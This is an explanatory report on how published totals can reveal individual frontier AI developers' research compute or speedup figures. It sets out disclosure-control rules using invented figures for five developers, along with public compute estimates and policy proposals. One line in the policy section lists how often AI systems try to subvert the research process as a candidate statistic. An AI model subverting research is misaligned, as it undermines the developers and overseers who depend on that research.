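# Identifying individual firms from aggregate reports when only a few AI developers exist

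## How a published total can reveal one firm's figure

Statistical disclosure control is the set of methods that statistical agencies use to publish figures about groups of people or firms without revealing any single member's figure. A published total can reveal one firm's figure to another, most simply when the total covers only two firms. Suppose an agency asks the only two mining companies in a region for their turnover, x₁ and x₂, promises to keep the answers confidential, and publishes the sum, X = x₁ + x₂. The first company can subtract its own turnover from the sum to get the second company's exact turnover, X − x₁ = x₂. The second company can calculate x₁ in the same way.

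*Magnitude tabular data*, a handbook chapter for statistical agencies, gives the mining example and then varies the number of firms. If the region has only one company, anyone who knows this can read its turnover from the table. If there are four, three would have to pool their figures to work out the fourth's. The chapter treats such a coalition as rather theoretical, but notes that a financial adviser who works for three of the companies could do the same calculation alone. If there are 51 companies and one accounts for 99 percent of the turnover, the total is a close approximation of that company's figure, and a rival only needs to know which company it is. Whether a total is safe to publish therefore depends on the firms' sizes as well as their number.

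The same arithmetic applies to frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. A government or an independent evaluator may want to publish how much computing capacity the industry uses for research, or how much AI is already speeding up that research. Only a few companies can supply the data, and each has commercial reasons to hide its figure from the others.

### Five invented developers

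The figures below are invented for five developers, A to E. Research compute is the computing capacity a developer uses for research and development, excluding what it uses to serve customers. Speedup is the speed of research or capability progress with AI help divided by its speed without it, so 1.0 means no gain.

| Developer | Research compute (units) | Speedup | Ceiling it can put on A's compute, given the total |
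|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 2.0 | (knows its own figure) |
| B | 300 | 1.8 | 700 |
| C | 150 | 1.5 | 850 |
| D | 100 | 1.3 | 900 |
| E | 50 | 1.1 | 950 |

The total research compute is 1,000 units. The simple mean of the speedups is 1.54, and the mean weighted by research compute is 1.75.

Now suppose an agency publishes only the total of 1,000. B can subtract its own 300, which leaves 700 for A, C, D and E combined. None of their figures can be negative, so A's is at most 700. That limit is 75 percent above A's true figure of 400. An outside reader has no figure to subtract and can conclude only that A's is at most 1,000.

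B gets the tightest ceiling on A because B has the most to subtract from the total. That ceiling exceeds A's true figure by 700 − 400 = 300, which is exactly the combined compute of C, D and E. For any total of non-negative figures, the closest upper estimate, in relative terms, that one contributor can make of another is the second-largest firm's estimate of the largest. Its error equals the combined figures of the remaining firms.

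*Statistical disclosure control in tabular data* (Castro, 2009) gives an example in which the smaller contributors do less to hide the largest one's figure. Five respondents contribute 55, 30, 10, 3 and 2 to a total of 100. The second-largest subtracts its own 30 from the total and learns that the largest contributed at most 70, only about 27 percent above the true 55. This example also has five contributors, but the three smallest contribute only 15 percent of the total, compared with 30 percent for C, D and E.

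Whether a ceiling 75 percent above the true figure is safe depends on how precise an estimate must be to do harm and on what B already knew. If B knows only that A has more research compute than B does, B can place A's figure between 300 and 700. If B also has good reason to think that C, D and E have at least 200 units between them, the ceiling drops to 500. Anyone who knows the figures for B, C, D and E can calculate A's exactly, since 1,000 − 600 = 400. Agencies have turned this reasoning into formal rules for deciding when to withhold a total.

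### What counts as disclosure

An aggregate is a published figure computed from several firms' data, such as the total of 1,000, a mean or a count. A reader who knows the number of firms can recover the total from the mean. B can multiply the mean speedup of 1.54 by five to get the sum of 7.7, then subtract its own 1.8, just as it did with compute.

A contributor is a firm whose data are included in an aggregate. Companies under the same ownership count as one contributor, so Google and its AI laboratory Google DeepMind are one contributor even if they submit separate forms. A cell is one published figure in a table, and a report with a single total counts as a table with one cell.

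An intruder is anyone who tries to work out a contributor's figure. B becomes an intruder just by subtracting one number it legitimately holds from another. Castro distinguishes external attackers, who have only the published table, from internal attackers, who contributed to it. Both may also have outside knowledge, meaning whatever they knew about the contributors before the report appeared.

Exact disclosure means learning a contributor's figure precisely, as in the two-firm case, while approximate disclosure means learning it to within a margin the publisher considers too narrow. Many agencies guard against both when they publish business figures. A rival planning its own investment gains nearly as much from knowing that firm A has between 390 and 410 units as from knowing that it has 400.

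Learning a firm's number also differs from learning which firm a number belongs to. When an agency publishes a total for firms A to E, everyone may know who contributed, but the amount each one reported is secret. When an evaluator writes that one unnamed developer measured a speedup of 2.0, only the developer's name is secret. Attaching a name to a figure or statement published without one is called re-identification. A report can allow either kind of disclosure, and a test for one will not necessarily catch the other.

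*Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methods*, a primer for US federal agencies, similarly distinguishes identity disclosure (someone can tell who a respondent is) from attribute disclosure (someone can link confidential information to that respondent). In tables, agencies generally do not mind if a reader can tell who took part, unless that leads to the confidential figure. In files with one record per respondent, they generally treat identification itself as disclosure, because anyone who identifies the respondent also learns the rest of the record.

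The primer also describes inferential disclosure, in which a reader predicts a respondent's figure from a statistical relationship, such as income from the price of a house. Some agencies disregard this risk, partly because statistics exist to show such relationships and partly because those relationships often predict individual values badly. The second reason is weaker in an industry of five companies, because any pattern across the group describes only those five.

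### Why firms are harder to hide than people

Disclosure control developed in national statistical offices, which collect data under a promise of confidentiality but must also publish useful statistics. In many countries the law requires them to protect the data. They also have a practical reason to do so. As *Magnitude tabular data* explains, a company that discovers a rival can read its turnover from a published table may refuse to answer the next survey, or may answer inaccurately if the survey is compulsory. Developers who report voluntarily can refuse even more easily, so one careless release could leave the publisher without data for the next round.

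When agencies publish data on people, they can often rely on the large number of people and on uncertainty about who took part to hide individuals' identities. *Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methods* describes a US household energy survey that questioned fewer than 7,000 households and scaled the answers up to represent the whole country. A reader who spots a combination of income and floor space that fits a neighbour cannot tell whether the neighbour was in the survey.

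Businesses rarely have that protection. A few firms report much larger values than the rest, and most business surveys include the largest firms with certainty because an estimate without them would be worthless. Sampling therefore does not protect the most visible firms. Breaking a table down by region or line of business also soon produces cells with one or two contributors.

Agencies that publish business tables usually assume that the likely intruder is a competitor, or someone else who knows the trade well. Such a person can often name the firms behind a figure and rank them by size. Frontier AI has all of these features in a strong form, because there is no large population to sample from and the companies most interested in A's research compute are its competitors, B, C, D and E.

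### How many frontier developers there are

Current reporting arrangements involve only a few companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026), an industry-wide assessment by an independent evaluator. Six companies have signed the White House's AI accord of September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, and reports that in December they agreed on dates for carrying out the accord.

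All four of METR's participants are among the six. One of the other two, Nvidia, mainly supplies AI chips, and whether it belongs in a total of research compute depends on what the total is meant to measure. Including it would raise the number of contributors by one, but Nvidia sells computing hardware to other developers and so may already have a good idea of their capacity.

With so few companies, one company's absence changes what the others can learn about each other, even if their own reports stay the same. In the invented example, if E stays out, the published total is 950 and B's upper limit for A's figure falls from 700 to 650. If D also stays out, the total is 850 and the limit is 550, which is 37.5 percent above A's actual figure. If C leaves too, only A and B remain, and B can calculate A's figure exactly.

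### Reports that exist, are due or were proposed

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, published a kind of aggregate report in December 2025. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems and is meant to show trends, not to "compare specific models or developers". But some of its charts trace the best score achieved so far, and a best score belongs to one system. A reader who knows which models came out shortly before a jump in the line can make a fair guess at whose system it was. This matters less than it would for research compute, because outsiders can test a released model themselves but can't measure how a developer divides its computing capacity.

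METR tentatively planned to repeat its exercise in late 2026, and California law calls for a yearly anonymised summary of safety incidents at frontier developers, starting in 2027. The White House accord, whose pledges are voluntary, does not so far include a joint statistical report. According to Stan, the companies pledged to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for those controls and board-level reviews of compliance are to follow by 31 January 2027.

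The closest that the United States has come to regular collection of compute data is a rule that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024. It would have required companies to notify the bureau every quarter if they were carrying out, or planned within six months, either of two activities:

- training a model with more than 10²⁶ computational operations;
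- acquiring or developing a computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, with its machines linked at over 300 gigabits per second.

The bureau would then have sent the company questions to answer within 30 days. The executive order behind the proposal, which President Biden signed in October 2023, also called for the location and total computing power of each large cluster. Companies did not have to separate research from serving customers under either document, so the returns would have covered more than research compute.

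The bureau estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds at the time. It called the information extremely sensitive and proposed to hold it as business confidential, under a statute that forbids publication unless the President determines that withholding the information would be contrary to the national defense. The proposal thus covered data collection but included no plan to publish totals. If the government had later wanted to publish a total, it would have covered at most 15 companies and possibly only one or two.

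The rule never got that far. President Trump had repealed the executive order by 24 January 2025 (DLA Piper, 2025). AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, lists the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) as proposed but not enacted.

Researchers have since taken up the idea with publication more clearly in view. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, recommend that governments develop systems for confidential reporting, potentially in the form of industry-wide aggregates. They name four promising candidates:

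- how far companies use AI in high-stakes research decisions;
- how often AI systems try to subvert the research process;
- how companies distribute compute across research activities;
- what share of research spending goes on compute.

They also propose surveys asking staff to estimate their own productivity gains from AI, which come close to a measure of speedup. They suggest that third parties could start from public sources to estimate compute and researcher headcount. Such estimates would be useful to the public but would also give an intruder a starting point for narrowing B's range for A.

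*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) likewise calls for standards for privacy-preserving reporting, though for capability evaluations, and asks how laboratories could regularly update regulators or trusted evaluators without revealing proprietary information. It does not specify the level of aggregation at which they should report. An industry of four to six companies has few workable levels, because any breakdown finer than the whole industry soon leaves only one or two firms in a cell.

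## Deciding what to protect, from whom, and what they already know

A test for a published total checks whether an intruder could estimate one firm's figure more closely than the publisher can tolerate. Before running the test, the publisher has to decide who counts as one firm, which figure is secret and how precise an estimate would do harm. It also has to make assumptions about who the intruder is and what the intruder already knows. In frontier AI, the intruder's knowledge is the hardest of these to make assumptions about, because outside researchers already publish estimates of each developer's computing capacity.

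### One owner, one contributor

The unit to protect is the contributor, meaning everything under one owner. Business surveys often collect separate returns from a company's branches, so *Magnitude tabular data* tells agencies to add these together before applying any rule.

Suppose a publisher skips this step with the invented developers, and A's 400 units arrive on two forms, 250 from one subsidiary and 150 from another. B, with 300, now looks like the largest contributor, and A's first subsidiary the second largest. That subsidiary could subtract its own 250 from the total of 1,000 and put B's figure at no more than 750, which is 150 percent too high. With the two forms combined, the closest estimate is B's estimate of A, 700, which is only 75 percent too high, so without grouping the total looks twice as safe as it is. Grouping also reflects what an intruder knows, since a parent company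 can see the figures of every business it owns.

Several AI developers need this treatment. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates the computing capacity of five developers. Three of them belong to larger companies: Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, also bought the coding-tool company Cursor in 2026. SpaceXAI and Cursor develop models together, and *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) says Epoch AI expects to group their compute from now on. If both sent returns to a statistical agency, they would count as one contributor.

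A takeover between two rounds of reporting can make a total less safe even if the number of machines stays the same. If B bought C, the invented total would still be 1,000, but the merged company would be the largest contributor with 450 units and A would be second with 400. A could then infer that the merged company has at most 600 units, only 33 percent above the true figure.

Rented hardware needs a separate decision about whether to count it under its owner or its user. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which holds more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and part of Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. If SpaceX reports this hardware as its owner and Anthropic reports it as its user, the total counts it twice. If hardware is counted only under its owner, very little is attributed to OpenAI and Anthropic, because they own very little of what they use.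 Epoch AI counts capacity by user, and research compute has to be totalled the same way.

### The figure, the date and the margin

Research compute is harder to define than turnover. Epoch AI could not cleanly separate DeepMind's work on frontier models from its support for Google's other businesses. Epoch AI also counts all the capacity available to a developer as used, even if some of it is idle. The publisher has to settle such points in its instructions to contributors. Vague definitions confuse all other readers, even if they might also confuse an intruder.

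The publisher also has to protect any figure that an intruder could convert into the secret one. OpenAI has disclosed that it used about 1.9 gigawatts of power for computing at the end of 2025. From this and the mix of chips Nvidia was selling, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the computing capacity of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gave 1.64 million. Electrical power and spending are thus close substitutes for compute, so a report that withholds a firm's research compute should also withhold its research power use and research computing bill.

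All contributors need the same reference date. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. At that pace, a figure grows by about 41 percent in three months, so one firm's September figure is hardly comparable with another's December figure.

This growth rate also helps in choosing the margin of error that counts as disclosure. When capacity quadruples every year, 10 percent is about 25 days' growth and 25 percent is about two months'. If a rival would gain from learning A's capacity to within two months' growth, the publisher should treat any estimate within 25 percent as disclosure. Research compute may grow more slowly than total capacity, so the same percentages would represent longer periods. A margin isn't useful if it is wider than the existing public uncertainty. If outsiders can already estimate a firm's capacity to within 40 percent, their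 estimate counts as disclosure under a 50 percent margin before the report comes out.

For speedups, the publisher should subtract 1.0, which represents no gain, and apply the margin to the gain that remains. Without this adjustment, someone who knows nothing about the five invented developers could guess 1.5 for all of them and appear to know each speedup to within 37 percent, only because every speedup includes that 1.0. When measured against the gain, the same guess is 50 percent too low for A, whose gain is 1.0, and 400 percent too high for E, whose gain is 0.1. Likewise, an estimate of A's speedup to within 10 percent, between 1.8 and 2.2, gives A's gain only to within 20 percent.

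### Four intruders

The UK's Government Analysis Function, in *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026), distinguishes motivated intruders from people who recognise someone in the data without trying. It uses "response knowledge" to mean knowing that a particular person or firm is in the data. A report on frontier AI, unlike a household survey, usually cannot hide who took part. METR, for example, named the four companies in its assessment. By comparison, the British law on business surveys bars the Office for National Statistics from revealing the exact number of contributors to a cell when there are fewer than five.

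The publisher can therefore assume that every intruder knows who the contributors are. Intruders differ in how many of the contributors' figures they hold.

| Intruder | Figures it holds | Ceiling it can put on A's 400 units | Excess over the true figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | None | 1,000 | 150% |
| Rival contributor B | B's 300 | 700 | 75% |
| B and C, pooling their figures | 450 combined | 550 | 37.5% |
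| Foreign intelligence service that has stolen B's figure | B's 300 | 700 | 75% |

An outsider may be a journalist or an investor who has only the published total and public sources, or it may be a supplier. OpenAI and Anthropic rent computers from companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and each supplier knows what it provides. A cloud company that supplies several developers is in much the same position as the financial adviser who works for three mining companies. But it knows their total capacity better than their research compute, because it may not be able to tell what they run on the machines.

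At least one contributor has already estimated a rival's capacity. OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. Some rivals also know part of another firm's figure. SpaceX rents roughly 280,000 H100-equivalents to Anthropic in Colossus 1 alone, and has agreed to rent a similar amount to Google from October 2026. Each lease gives SpaceX a minimum for its tenant's total capacity. But firms in the industry can't see all of their rivals' figures. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company has no access to other developers' training figures.

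If D pooled its figures with B and C, the three could work out that A's figure is at most 450. A publisher can rarely tell how large a pool to plan for. *Magnitude tabular data* gives the example of a cell of 100 companies, 99 of which are listed on the stock market and must publish the figures they contribute. Anyone can subtract those 99 figures from the total to find the last company's, without any collusion. Treating every cell with fewer than 101 contributors as unsafe is probably not the right response, according to the chapter.

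With only five contributors, one voluntary publication has a large effect. If C printed its figure of 150 on its website, B could lower its ceiling for A from 700 to 550, just as if C had joined a pool. Developers have begun to publish this kind of information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. A firm that publishes its own figure no longer needs protection for it, but the other firms' figures become easier to infer because fewer unknowns remain in the total.

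A foreign intelligence service that has stolen B's figure can do the same subtraction as B, so a total that is safe against B is also safe against the service, provided the two have the same outside knowledge. The publisher will probably not know about the theft, and a confidentiality agreement among contributors would not restrain the service. If the service has broken into two firms, it can subtract both their figures, as a coalition of those firms could, even if the firms themselves would never share anything. A publisher who dismisses coalitions because competitors do not trust one another should therefore still consider testing whether the total is safe against someone who holds two firms' figures.

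### Public estimates of capacity

All four intruders can also read what is already public. Epoch AI's launch figures for December 2025 cover each developer's entire capacity, including the part that serves customers. The last column below gives the largest possible error in the median if the true figure lies within the interval. For example, if Anthropic had 842,000 H100-equivalents, the median would be 348,000 too high, an error of 41 percent of the true figure.

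| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent interval | Largest error, as a share of the true figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 39% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 57% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 41% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 64% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 12% |

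SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval largely because of its owner's filings. In papers for its share sale, SpaceX stated that Colossus 1 and 2 together supply about 1.0 gigawatt. An agency that withheld SpaceXAI's capacity would be hiding something that investors can already work out. The definition of personal information in the UK's Statistics and Registration Service Act extends to organisations and includes anything a reader could deduce from the statistics together with other published information. A publisher that follows this standard has to read the contributors' filings before testing its own table.

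Google and Meta also publish detailed accounts, but these do not separate the AI laboratory from the rest of the company. Epoch AI first estimates the parent company's whole fleet, then the laboratory's share of it. For Meta, it estimates that share at between 33 and 80 percent, based partly on offhand remarks in a podcast.

There is some reason to doubt the stated intervals. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that they come from simulations combining many uncertain inputs, and that choosing those inputs involves some guesswork. Even if every interval were calibrated and the errors were independent, there would be a 41 percent chance that at least one of the five true figures lay outside its interval. Epoch AI's methodology page also gives a slightly different estimate for SpaceXAI, of 635,000 with an interval from 587,000 to 787,000. With that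 estimate, the largest error is 19 percent instead of 12.

The evidence on Anthropic conflicts more seriously. OpenAI's memo implies that Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, yet Anthropic reportedly spent 42 percent as much on cloud computing that year ($6.8 billion against $16.3 billion). Capacity added late in the year or cheaper chips might explain the gap. Epoch AI relied mainly on the memo but widened the interval around its estimate because a company's estimate of a competitor may be biased.

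An intruder who wants to estimate research compute at the end of 2026 has two further problems. First, the available estimates are a year old, and spending has risen sharply since. Anthropic, too, now files its accounts for investors, and Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts its spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Second, the intruder must guess how much of the capacity goes to research. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, but that split had changed since 2024, and other developers may divide theirs differently. Someone who assumes a share of 50 percent when the true share is 40 percent will overestimate research compute by a quarter, even if their figure for total capacity is exact.

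### What outsiders know about speedups

Much less is publicly known about speedups, and most of it concerns one company. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams. The median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, the company's newest model at the time, as without any AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the true gain was probably somewhat lower. It also reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

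Neither number is a speedup in the sense used for developers A to E. Someone who produces four times as much does not make the laboratory four times faster if experiments still have to wait for computers. Outside researchers disagree about the poll. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that a gain of that size would radically change its author's expectations about how soon powerful AI will arrive. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assesses the company's account of automated research, but it draws partly on evidence the public cannot see. An intruder therefore has a rough idea of Anthropic's speedup and very little information about the others.

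### A plausible range for q

The prior-posterior rule represents an intruder's outside knowledge with a single number, q, meaning that the intruder already knows the other contributions to within q percent. For total capacity, Epoch AI's intervals suggest errors of up to 12 percent for the best-documented developer and 64 percent for the worst-documented. For research compute, the unknown research share and the age of the estimates raise q, while private knowledge from leases and leaked memos lowers it. A reasonable range is about 15 to 65 percent, and a cautious publisher should start at the lower end because the most likely intruder is a well-informed rival.

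To estimate A's compute, B subtracts its estimate of the combined figure for C, D and E, which is actually 300 units, from its ceiling of 700. If B's estimate of that combined figure is within 65 percent, its estimate of A is off by at most 195 units, or 49 percent of A's 400. If it is within 15 percent, the error is at most 45 units, or 11 percent. The same published total could therefore pass a test that assumes 65 percent and fail one that assumes 15 percent.

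B needs only the sum of the other firms' figures, which it may estimate more accurately than the errors on single firms suggest. Suppose B's estimates of C, D and E are each typically off by 40 percent, or 60, 40 and 20 units. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error in the sum is about 75 units, or 25 percent. If the estimates are all too high or all too low, the error is 120 units, or 40 percent. Real estimates fall somewhere in between because they share some assumptions. For example, Epoch AI's model of Anthropic uses figures for Nvidia chips from its model of OpenAI.

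There is no published interval for speedups from which to calculate q. A publisher can start with q at 100 percent of the gain for every developer except Anthropic, and use a lower value for Anthropic. Setting q at 100 percent assumes that the intruder knows only that AI does not slow research down.

### When public estimates are wrong

Developers dispute some of what outsiders believe about them. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, stated that public estimates of the compute used to train the company's Claude models had typically been too high, and that most of the models it released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic had earlier contacted a writer to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also below that level, and Willison (2025) posted the writer's correction.

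One forum discussion shows how far off a careful estimate can be. In the comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov, who had published detailed estimates of training costs, recalled estimating that the Claude Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, the work of about 50,000 H100 chips. After Kaplan's statement, Nesov halved the number of chips and revised several assumptions about how Anthropic trains and runs its models. Nesov also noted that "most" in Kaplan's statement allows exceptions, so the company's largest models may well have used more.

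Kaplan's statement concerns the compute used to train one model, whereas Epoch AI estimates a company's whole fleet, so the statement does not directly test Epoch AI's figures. A company that trains its models with less compute may run more experiments on the same machines. The statement does suggest that an intruder can be confident and wrong, and that the true errors may therefore be larger than the stated ones. Larger errors would justify a higher q, which would make more totals publishable.

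But an intruder can correct some errors. Suppose an outside group overestimates the research compute of all five invented developers by 30 percent and publishes 520, 390, 195, 130 and 65. B knows that its own figure is 300, not 390. If B guesses that the group overestimated every developer by the same percentage, it can divide 520 by 1.3 and get A's exact figure, 400, without any official report.

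A published total lets everyone else make the same correction. The five estimates add up to 1,300, so an outsider who sees an official total of 1,000 can scale them all down by the same factor, which again gives 400 for A. In practice the errors would differ from firm to firm, so the result would be less exact. But any reader could still check Epoch AI's five medians, which add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, against an official total for the same quantity. A publisher should therefore raise q only for errors that vary between firms, because readers can use the total to remove an error that all the estimates share.

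## Testing a total with minimum-count and dominance rules

Statistical agencies usually decide whether to publish a total by checking it against a rule with preset thresholds. Four rules are in common use. The simplest uses only the number of contributors. Two others use the contributors' figures, and the fourth uses those figures plus an assumption about what an intruder already knows.

In the formulas, x₁ is the largest of the N contributions, x₂ is the second largest, and so on. X is the total, and R is the remainder after subtracting the two largest contributions, so R = X − x₁ − x₂. In the invented example, x₁ is A's 400 units, x₂ is B's 300, X is 1,000, and R is the 300 units that C, D and E contribute together.

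| Rule | Withhold the total if |
|---|---|
| Minimum count of m | N < m |
| (n,k) dominance | x₁ + … + xₙ > (k/100) × X |
| p% | R < (p/100) × x₁ |
| (p,q), or prior-posterior | (q/100) × R < (p/100) × x₁ |

The last three rules make sense only if no contribution can be negative, which is true of research compute.

### Counting firms and measuring their shares

The usual minimum count is three, the smallest number that stops a single contributor from calculating another's figure exactly. If c contributors might pool their figures, *Magnitude tabular data* sets the minimum at c + 2, so that the pool lacks at least two figures. Five developers are therefore enough to stop any three who pool their figures from calculating another's exactly.

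A minimum-count rule ignores how much each developer contributes to the total. If A had 960 units and the other four developers had 10 each, the total of 1,000 would still pass. But B could subtract its own 10 units and conclude that A had at most 990, which is only about 3 percent above A's actual figure.

Dominance rules catch that case. Under a (1,50) rule, the publisher withholds a total if the largest contributor supplies more than 50 percent of it. Under a (2,85) rule, the publisher withholds it if the two largest together supply more than 85 percent. A supplies 960 of the 1,000 units, so the total would fail both rules.

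A rule that tests only the largest firm's share can miss a second large firm. *Magnitude tabular data* gives the example of a total of 100,000 whose two largest contributions are 50,000 and 49,000. The total passes a (1,90) rule because the largest firm contributes only half of it. But the second firm can subtract its own figure from the total and estimate the largest contribution at 51,000, which is 2 percent too high.

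The threshold also has to suit the number of firms. Merola's *Safety Rules in Statistical Disclosure Control for Tabular Data* reports that common choices are 2 or 3 for n and 60 to 80 for k, but finds no agreement on the right values. In an industry of three firms, the two largest always have at least two-thirds of the total, so a (2,60) rule would block every total, even if all three firms were the same size. A (3,60) rule would block any total from five firms unless all five were the same size.

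### The second-largest firm's estimate of the largest

The p% rule sets a minimum error for the best estimate that one contributor can make of another's figure. If contributor s subtracts its own figure from the total to estimate x_t, the figure of contributor t, it gets X − x_s. That is too high by the combined figure of all the other firms, so the relative error is

(X − x_s − x_t) / x_t.

The numerator of this fraction is smallest when s and t are the two largest firms, because the remaining firms then have the smallest combined total. The denominator is largest when t is the largest firm. Both conditions hold when the second-largest firm estimates the largest, so no other pair can produce a smaller relative error. Daalmans and de Waal (2010) prove the result in essentially this way in *A general formulation of the secondary cell suppression problem*.

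The invented developers show the pattern. Each entry below is the percentage by which the intruder's upper estimate exceeds the target's true figure.

| Target | Intruder A | Intruder B | Intruder C | Intruder D | Intruder E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (400) | – | 75% | 113% | 125% | 138% |
| B (300) | 100% | – | 183% | 200% | 217% |
| C (150) | 300% | 367% | – | 500% | 533% |
| D (100) | 500% | 600% | 750% | – | 850% |
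| E (50) | 1,100% | 1,300% | 1,600% | 1,700% | – |

The smallest error in the table is 75 percent, for B's estimate of A. If that error is large enough, so are all the others, and the publisher needs to check only that pair. In the worst case the estimate is off by R, so the publisher requires R to be at least p percent of x₁, which is called the p% rule.

With only one or two contributors, R is zero and the total fails whatever the value of p, so the p% rule already includes a minimum count of three. If c firms pool their figures to estimate the largest firm's figure, the most accurate estimate comes from the second-largest firm and those ranked just below it. Their error is the combined figure of all the firms other than the target and those in the pool.

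### Adding what the intruder already knows

Under the p% rule, the publisher assumes that B knows nothing about C, D and E except that their figures cannot be negative. Under the (p,q) rule, the publisher instead assumes that B can already estimate R to within q percent.

Call B's estimate R̂. B subtracts both its own figure and R̂ from the total:

X − x₂ − R̂ = x₁ + (R − R̂).

B's error on A is therefore the same size, in units, as its error on the three smaller firms, which is at most (q/100) × R. The total is safe only if this maximum is at least (p/100) × x₁. Since R̂ may be too high or too low, B can obtain both a lower and an upper limit for A. Daalmans and de Waal show that testing the lower limit gives the same rule.

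Setting q at 100 gives the p% rule again. If B has no information about R, it can use the estimate R̂ = 0, which is off by 100 percent of R. *Methods for Tabular Data*, a chapter of the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (2005), makes the same assumption in another form, which is that each contributor knows only that a rival's figure lies between zero and twice its true value.

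Only the ratio of p to q affects the result. A (15,50) rule is equivalent to a 30% rule, because 15 is 30 percent of 50. A (15,10) rule is equivalent to a 150% rule, so the firms outside the top two must together be at least one and a half times as large as the largest firm. A total with three contributors cannot meet this requirement, because R is then the third firm's figure, which cannot exceed the largest firm's.

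### Thresholds that agencies publish

*Current Federal Statistical Agency Practices*, another chapter of the committee's report, describes the rules at 14 US agencies as of 2004 and 2005. The committee has since replaced the report with a Data Protection Toolkit, so some thresholds may have changed.

| Agency | Minimum count | Other rule for totals | Parameters of the other rule |
|---|---|---|---|
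| Economic Research Service | 3 nonzero reports | (1,60) | Published |
| National Center for Health Statistics | 5 | (1,60) | Published |
| Internal Revenue Service | 3 for a state or larger area, 10 for smaller areas | None listed | – |
| Energy Information Administration | 3 | (p,q), sometimes with a second rule | Secret |
| Census Bureau, economic census | 3, through the p% rule | p% | Secret |
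| Bureau of Labor Statistics | Secret | p% or (n,k), depending on the survey | Secret |

Most agencies that published their dominance thresholds tested only the largest contributor's share of the total, with limits from 50 to 80 percent. A (1,50) rule is therefore at the strict end of published practice. In one place the chapter describes the National Agricultural Statistics Service's parameters as published, and in another it describes them as confidential.

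Linehan and Dineen's *CSO Best Practice for Statistical Disclosure Control of Tabular Data* gives (2,80) as a common version of the dominance rule and five as a frequent minimum count for business statistics. These are illustrations, since the Irish statistics office lets the staff responsible for each dataset choose the threshold but requires them to record their reasons.

### Why some agencies keep theirs secret

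An intruder who knows the thresholds can use them to narrow an estimate. *Methods for Tabular Data* gives the example of a withheld figure that a reader can place between 80 and 120 by using the published totals around it. If the reader also knows that the agency aimed for a range of 20 percent either side of the true value, the value must be 100.

A report with a single published total has a similar weakness, because anyone who knows the rule can infer that the total passed it. If the publisher of the invented total announced that it used a (1,50) rule, every reader would know that no developer had more than 500 units. An outsider's upper limit for A's units would fall from 1,000 to 500, only 25 percent above the true figure, and B's upper limit for A's units would fall from 700 to 500.

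How much the other rules reveal depends on their parameters. B knows that A's figure and R add up to 700. If B also knows that the total passed a 15% rule, then R is at least 0.15 times A's figure, and A has at most 700 / 1.15, or about 609 units. If the publisher had instead announced a (15,25) rule, R would have to be at least 0.6 times A's figure. A would then have at most 700 / 1.6, or 437.5 units, which is only 9 percent above its true figure. The announcement would let B estimate A's figure more closely than the 15 percent margin that the rule was meant to protect.

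*Magnitude tabular data* calls secrecy "absolutely essential" for the parameters of dominance and p% rules. Agencies can still name the type of rule they use, as the Census Bureau does. An AI publisher could not safely share the parameters with the developers, even in confidence, because the developers are the most likely intruders. Keeping the parameters secret also prevents outsiders from checking how strict the test was.

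### Testing the five developers' total

Suppose the publisher wants nobody to be able to estimate a developer's research compute to within 15 percent. For A, that is a margin of 60 units. The invented total of 1,000 gives these results:

| Test | What the publisher compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum count of 3 | 5 contributors | Pass |
| (1,50) | A's share of 40% with the limit of 50% | Pass |
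| (2,85) | A and B's share of 70% with the limit of 85% | Pass |
| 15% rule | B's error on A of 300 units, or 75%, with the minimum of 15% | Pass |
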